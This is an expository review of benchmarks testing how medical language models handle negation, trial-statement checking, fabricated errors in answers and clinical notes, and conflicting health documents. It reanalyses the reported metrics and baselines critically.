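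Models trained on people's labels scored on average 0.042 higher than those trained on large models' labels when they had at most 840 training reports, and 0.022 higher when they had at least 1,260. GPT-5.3 Chat was the best of the three large models, but small models trained on its labels did no better on average than those trained on the other two models' labels.

Distillation takes much less human time than labelling by hand. The researchers estimate that people would need 63 to 126 hours to label the 4,200 reports. Writing the prompt took 6 to 12 hours, and GPT-5.3 Chat then cost about $76 to run. Once trained, ALBERT processed the 1,200 test reports in 57 seconds for about one cent, while GPT-5.3 Chat took 35 minutes and cost $21.80.

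Weng and colleagues also looked at 29 alert words that ALBERT handled correctly when trained on people's labels but wrongly when trained on GPT-5.3 Chat's. GPT-5.3 Chat had made the same mistake in 13 of these cases. In 11 of the other 16, the ALBERT model trained on its labels deleted a word it should have kept, so a real or suspected finding would have raised no alert. F1 weights these errors and false alarms equally.

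The high scores also depend on how the test was designed. A model had to classify the alert word correctly, but it didn't have to find exactly where the negation ended. The training and test reports came from the same hospital, so scores could be lower elsewhere. The researchers also counted a finding as negated if a technical problem, such as patient movement, kept the radiologist from assessing it. That makes sense for pager messages, but software that searches for patients who need a repeat scan would have to distinguish "not seen" from "not assessable".

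Models that read the X-ray itself can also mishandle negation. In *CXR-ContraBench*, Fang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed models chest X-rays and asked which finding was present, with options such as "Consolidation", "No consolidation" and "Atelectasis" (a collapsed area of lung). MedGemma 4B chose correctly 31.5% of the time, Qwen2.5-VL 7B 30.2% and GPT-4o 62.6%. In a larger run of 135,754 questions, MedGemma and Qwen each chose the negated option more than 62% of the time, although the finding was present. On a matched set of questions without a negated option, MedGemma's accuracy rose from 30% to 57% and Qwen's from 30% to 46%, but GPT-4o's fell from 62% to 46%, so negation explains only some of the errors. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the number of negated answers from 153 to 122 for MedGemma and from 153 to 57 for Qwen. A fixed rule that changed "No consolidation" to "Consolidation"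 whenever the question asked for a present finding raised both models above 95%. The rule works without using the image because "No consolidation" can't be the right answer to that question, so it would not help a doctor who asks whether the patient has consolidation.

### Statements about clinical trials

Checking a claim against a trial report is harder than finding a negated word, because the model has to compare two texts. Jullien and colleagues organised a 2024 competition in which models checked each statement about breast cancer trials against a section of one report or sections from two. One statement said that the treatment lasted 14 days. Changing this to "2 weeks" kept the statement's meaning, while changing it to "3 hours" reversed its label.

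Twenty-five teams described their systems in papers. On average, the systems scored 0.719 for Faithfulness, which measures how often a correct answer changes when it should, and 0.67 for Consistency, which measures how often an answer stays the same when the correct label does. The table shows seven of the systems.

| Model | F1 on unedited statements | Faithfulness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
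| Mixtral 8x7B, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| SOLAR 10.7B, fine-tuned | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| SciFive, fine-tuned | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| BART, fine-tuned | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

GPT-4 and DeBERTa had nearly the same F1, but GPT-4 was much better at changing its answer when the statement changed. F1 doesn't measure this, because the organisers computed it only on the 500 original statements.

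#### How a useless model can score 0.66

BART's scores are almost exactly what a model would get by always answering "entailment". If half of the original statements follow from their reports, such a model would have an F1 of 2/3 for the entailment label, by the same arithmetic that gives 2/3 to a model that flags every clinical note as wrong. Its faithfulness would be 0, because its answer never changes.

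Consistency needs more explanation. By the published formula, a model that never changes its answer scores 1, but BART scored 0.39. The scoring program may instead have counted how many of the edited statements with an unchanged label the model got right. There were 5,000 edited statements. Of these, 3,224 kept their meaning. The other 1,776 were contradictory rewrites, and about half of those, 888, came from statements that were already contradictions and so kept their label. A model that always answers "entailment" would get about half of the 3,224 right and none of the 888:

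$$\frac{1{,}612}{3{,}224 + 888} \approx 0.39$$

This matches BART's score. The paper describes its F1 as a macro average, the mean of the F1 scores for the two labels, so the constant answer would score only 1/3. BART's three scores fit together much better if the program computed F1 for entailment alone. If so, the baseline for F1 in this competition is about 0.67, and the best system's 0.80 is less impressive than it looks. It would also mean that the average system got about two thirds of the label-preserving edits right, which is a stricter measure than the formula describes.

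#### Changing the answer too readily

Other systems had the opposite bias. Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues used SOLAR without extra training, and with no examples in the prompt it scored 0.90 for Faithfulness but only 0.63 for F1. Adding two worked examples raised F1 to 0.71 and lowered Faithfulness to 0.83. They concluded that the model tended to treat any change in wording as a conflict, which raises Faithfulness in this task.

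The model made stranger errors with numbers. One trial had a 21-day treatment cycle. When a statement gave a different length, the model accepted 28, 30 and 31 days as matching but rejected the other lengths the team tried between 26 and 34. The accepted values are all lengths of a month, so the model seems to have matched the numbers by association.

Systems trained on additional data, which in some cases included edits like those in the test, scored 0.13 higher on Faithfulness and 0.06 higher on Consistency. Jullien and colleagues caution that such systems may not cope with other kinds of edit. Among the ten systems with the highest F1, F1 and Consistency were almost uncorrelated (rank correlation −0.12), so a hospital choosing among them by F1 would learn little about their Consistency.

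### One wrong word in a medical answer

In the trial task, the model always has the right report to check. Software that checks a chatbot's medical answers often has to find the evidence first, and may find the wrong passage or none. *MEDFABRIC* (Kwok, Qian and colleagues, May 2026) measures how much this matters, using 646 pairs of answers to medical questions, one correct and one containing a made-up error. Most pairs differ by a single edit. In one pair, the correct answer reports increased mortality in people "with" head injuries and the false one has "without". The model sees one answer at a time and decides whether it is true.

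GPT-4o wrote both members of each pair in MedFabric. In an earlier dataset, people wrote the true answers and a model wrote the false ones, and a simple classifier could tell them apart 88% of the time from word choice alone. The same kind of classifier did no better than chance on MedFabric.

The main results are macro F1 scores, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 33.3%. The researchers varied the passage that the model received with each answer.

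| Model | Right passage | Passage found by search | No passage | Wrong passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 89.5% | 60.2% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 71.1% | 68.2% | 57.4% | 35.0% |

The paper's abstract gives 91% and 35% as the scores of one strong model, but the 35% is from Qwen3 4B, a small model. GPT-4o fell to 47.2%.

Kwok and colleagues conclude that models trust wrong passages, which mislead them. Another explanation fits the figures at least as well. The wrong passages were mostly off topic. Their average similarity to the question, measured by shared words, was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the right passages. A model that finds no support for an answer in the passage may call every answer false, which would be reasonable but not useful. Qwen's score is close to what it would get by doing this.

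The right passage helped some systems more than others. A DeBERTa classifier trained on general natural language inference (NLI) scored only 56.6% with it, so a general NLI model would be a poor choice for this task. BioMistral 7B, a medical model, scored 34.3% without a passage and 40.2% with the right one.

GPT-4o's score of 60.2% without a passage may also understate its ability, because the researchers kept a false answer only if GPT-4o had preferred it to the true one. Two Qwen models also struggled with the pairs, which suggests that the test isn't hard just for GPT-4o.

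#### Which edits were hardest to catch

Negation flips had the lowest detection rate when a model checked the answers against evidence.

| Type of edit | Share of the test | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Negation flipped | 10.7% | 58.8% |
| Medical term replaced | 54.2% | 66.2% |
| Unsupported clause added | 2.0% | 66.7% |
| Number or dose changed | 30.5% | 76.5% |
| Direction reversed ("higher" to "lower") | 2.6% | 82.4% |

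A changed dose is easy to check because the model only has to see whether the number is in the passage. When "with" becomes "without", every medical term in the answer still matches the passage, so the model has to work out what the passage says about those terms. But the test has only about 70 negation flips, so the seven-point gap between them and replaced terms could be chance, though the gap between negation flips and changed numbers is more convincing.

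#### Refusing to answer

Kwok and colleagues also tested a simple gate that measures how many words the question and passage share and sends the case to a person if the overlap is low. They mixed right and wrong passages in equal numbers. Without the gate, the detector scored 61.0%. With the gate, it answered about half of the cases. Of those, 99% had the right passage, and the detector scored 74.2%.

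The gate works well here because off-topic passages are easy to spot. A passage about the right drug but the wrong group of patients would be a more realistic mistake, and it would probably get through because it shares many words with the question. The even mix is also artificial, since ordinary search found the right passage for 93–97% of the questions.

#### The human baseline and the labels

Three people with biomedical training tried to spot the false answers in 120 pairs. Their majority vote scored 53.3%, and individual scores ranged from 54.2% to 57.5%. Kwok and colleagues call them "expert clinicians" in the abstract, but suggest in the limitations that the study be repeated with licensed clinicians. The three saw only a short extract of the evidence, which often left out the fact needed to settle the question. Kwok and colleagues treat the human score as a limit on what any system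 could achieve with such evidence, but GPT-4o scored 89.5% with the passage that a search had found. The human score is better read as the result of a hard task with incomplete information.

The researchers used the same 120 pairs to check the labels. The three annotators disagreed about 73 pairs, and the researchers settled these disagreements by reading the full source documents. They confirmed an error in 85.8% of the answers labeled false. Most of the rest made plausible claims that the source neither supported nor contradicted. About one in seven answers labeled false may therefore be true, and a detector that accepts one would lose points.

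### Two versions of the same patient's note

A doctor's note often has no reference text, so a model checking it for errors has to rely on the note and its own medical knowledge. In August 2026, Zhang and Beheshti tested 15 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of paired notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. In one pair, both notes describe the same infection, but one names the wrong bacterium, and the model should flag only that one.

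| Model | Wrong notes flagged | Correct notes cleared | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 69.4% | 51.4% | 28.0% |
| UltraMedical 70B | 47.0% | 73.5% | 25.7% |
| MedGemma 27B | 61.2% | 56.0% | 23.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.6% | 51.4% | 20.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.2% | 21.0% | 10.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.2% | 7.2% | 4.6% |

Thirteen of the 15 models got both notes right in fewer than 25% of pairs, the rate expected from tossing a coin. A model can score below this rate and still tell wrong notes from correct ones, because the score also depends on how often it flags notes. A model that flags notes at random with probability $p$ gets a pair right with probability $p(1-p)$, which is 25% when $p$ is 0.5 but only 9% when $p$ is 0.9. Gemma 3 27B flagged 85% of the wrong notes and 79% of the correct ones, so it could tell them apart slightly, but it flagged so many notes that it rarely got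 a pair right. Even Qwen 3 32B flagged nearly half of the correct notes.

If a model's answers to the two notes in a pair were independent, the rate of getting both right would be the product of the first two columns. The actual rate was lower in all 60 combinations of model and test set, averaging 73% of that product. The two notes share nearly all of their text, so whatever leads a model to flag one probably leads it to flag the other.

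Models that flagged nearly everything scored high on F1. On the main English set, the three models with the highest F1 (Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B) got the fewest pairs right, between 4.5% and 5.9%.

How often the models flagged notes also changed with the language and the prompt. Qwen 3 8B flagged 36% of the Chinese notes and 69% of the Japanese notes, although more of the Japanese notes contained errors, which could explain some of the difference. Llama 3.1 70B got between 9% and 45% of pairs right on one English set, depending on the prompt and how the researchers sampled its answers. Medical training helped in four of five comparisons. The gain was largest for Gemma 3 27B, whose medical version, MedGemma, scored more than twice as high.

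When a model flagged both notes of a pair in the main English set, it cited the relevant sentence in both notes 38% of the time and in neither note 18% of the time.

The researchers ran one closed model, GPT-5 mini, and only on that set. It got 42.3% of pairs right, compared with 24.3% for the best open model. Stronger models have appeared since, so the open models' results are weak evidence about the best systems of December 2026. The errors in the notes are all replaced facts, such as a wrong diagnosis or drug, so the study doesn't cover notes that lost a "no" during dictation.

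### When medical sources disagree

Sources sometimes disagree with each other even when nothing is wrong with the search or the reading. In *HealthContradict*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) collected 920 pairs of documents that give opposite answers to a health question, such as "Can coffee help you lose weight?". They took the correct answer to each question from scientific evidence, then asked models to answer yes or no with one document, both or neither.

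| Model | No document | Correct one only | Incorrect one only | Both, correct one first | Both, incorrect one first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 94.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 83.3% | 78.8% |
| Meditron3 8B | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% | 79.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.3% | 76.7% | 54.7% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 59.6% | 54.4% |

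GPT-4o did well with conflicting documents when the correct one came first, but its accuracy fell by 13 points when the incorrect one came first. The order of search results could therefore change the advice a patient receives. But Meditron3, a medical version of Llama 3.1, scored about the same in either order, and Qwen2.5 did slightly better when the incorrect document came first.

Two of the small models did worse with the correct document than with none. The documents average 2,347 words, and the longest has more than 30,000, so a small model may lose track of the question.

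The low scores with only an incorrect document are partly due to the prompt, which told the models to answer from the document. A model that repeated the document's false claim was following instructions. A fairer test of judgment would include an instruction to point out when a document looks wrong.

The correct answer was "no" for 73.5% of the items, so a model that always said "no" would score only four points below GPT-4o's score without a document. The scores without a document also depend heavily on a few questions, because the 920 items cover only 81 different ones.

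In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how conflicting research affects longer answers. They asked six standard questions about each of 1,476 Australian medicines, such as how to use it and what its side effects are. Five open models answered from five abstracts of medical papers, and the researchers compared the answers with the official patient leaflets.

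They chose either the abstracts most relevant to the question, those that contradicted the others most, or those that contradicted the others least. They measured quality with ROUGE-1, which counts the words an answer shares with the leaflet. The paper reports that scores fell by 18.2% on average with the most contradictory abstracts, but its table shows a fall of about 12%, from an average of 0.131 to 0.114.

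Contradiction probably explains only a small part of even that fall. The average was already down to 0.118 with the least contradictory abstracts, so most of the drop appeared as soon as the models stopped getting the most relevant abstracts. Going from the least to the most contradictory abstracts lowered the score by only about another 4%.

The method for finding contradictions adds more uncertainty. An NLI model scored pairs of similar sentences from two abstracts, and the highest score became the score for the two abstracts. The model was trained partly on MedNLI, whose hypotheses contain hints about their labels. Two trials can also report different results because they studied different patients, and a classifier that compares single sentences could easily count that as a contradiction. Javadi and colleagues found more high contradiction scores among abstracts published since 2010 than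 among older ones, which they attribute to the growth of research and to newer findings that overturned old advice. Changes in how researchers write abstracts could also produce more high scores.

Word overlap is also a poor measure of whether a model reproduces a medicine leaflet's advice correctly. If the leaflet reads "do not take this medicine with alcohol" and a model outputs "take this medicine with alcohol", the output contains five of the instruction's seven words but gives the opposite advice.
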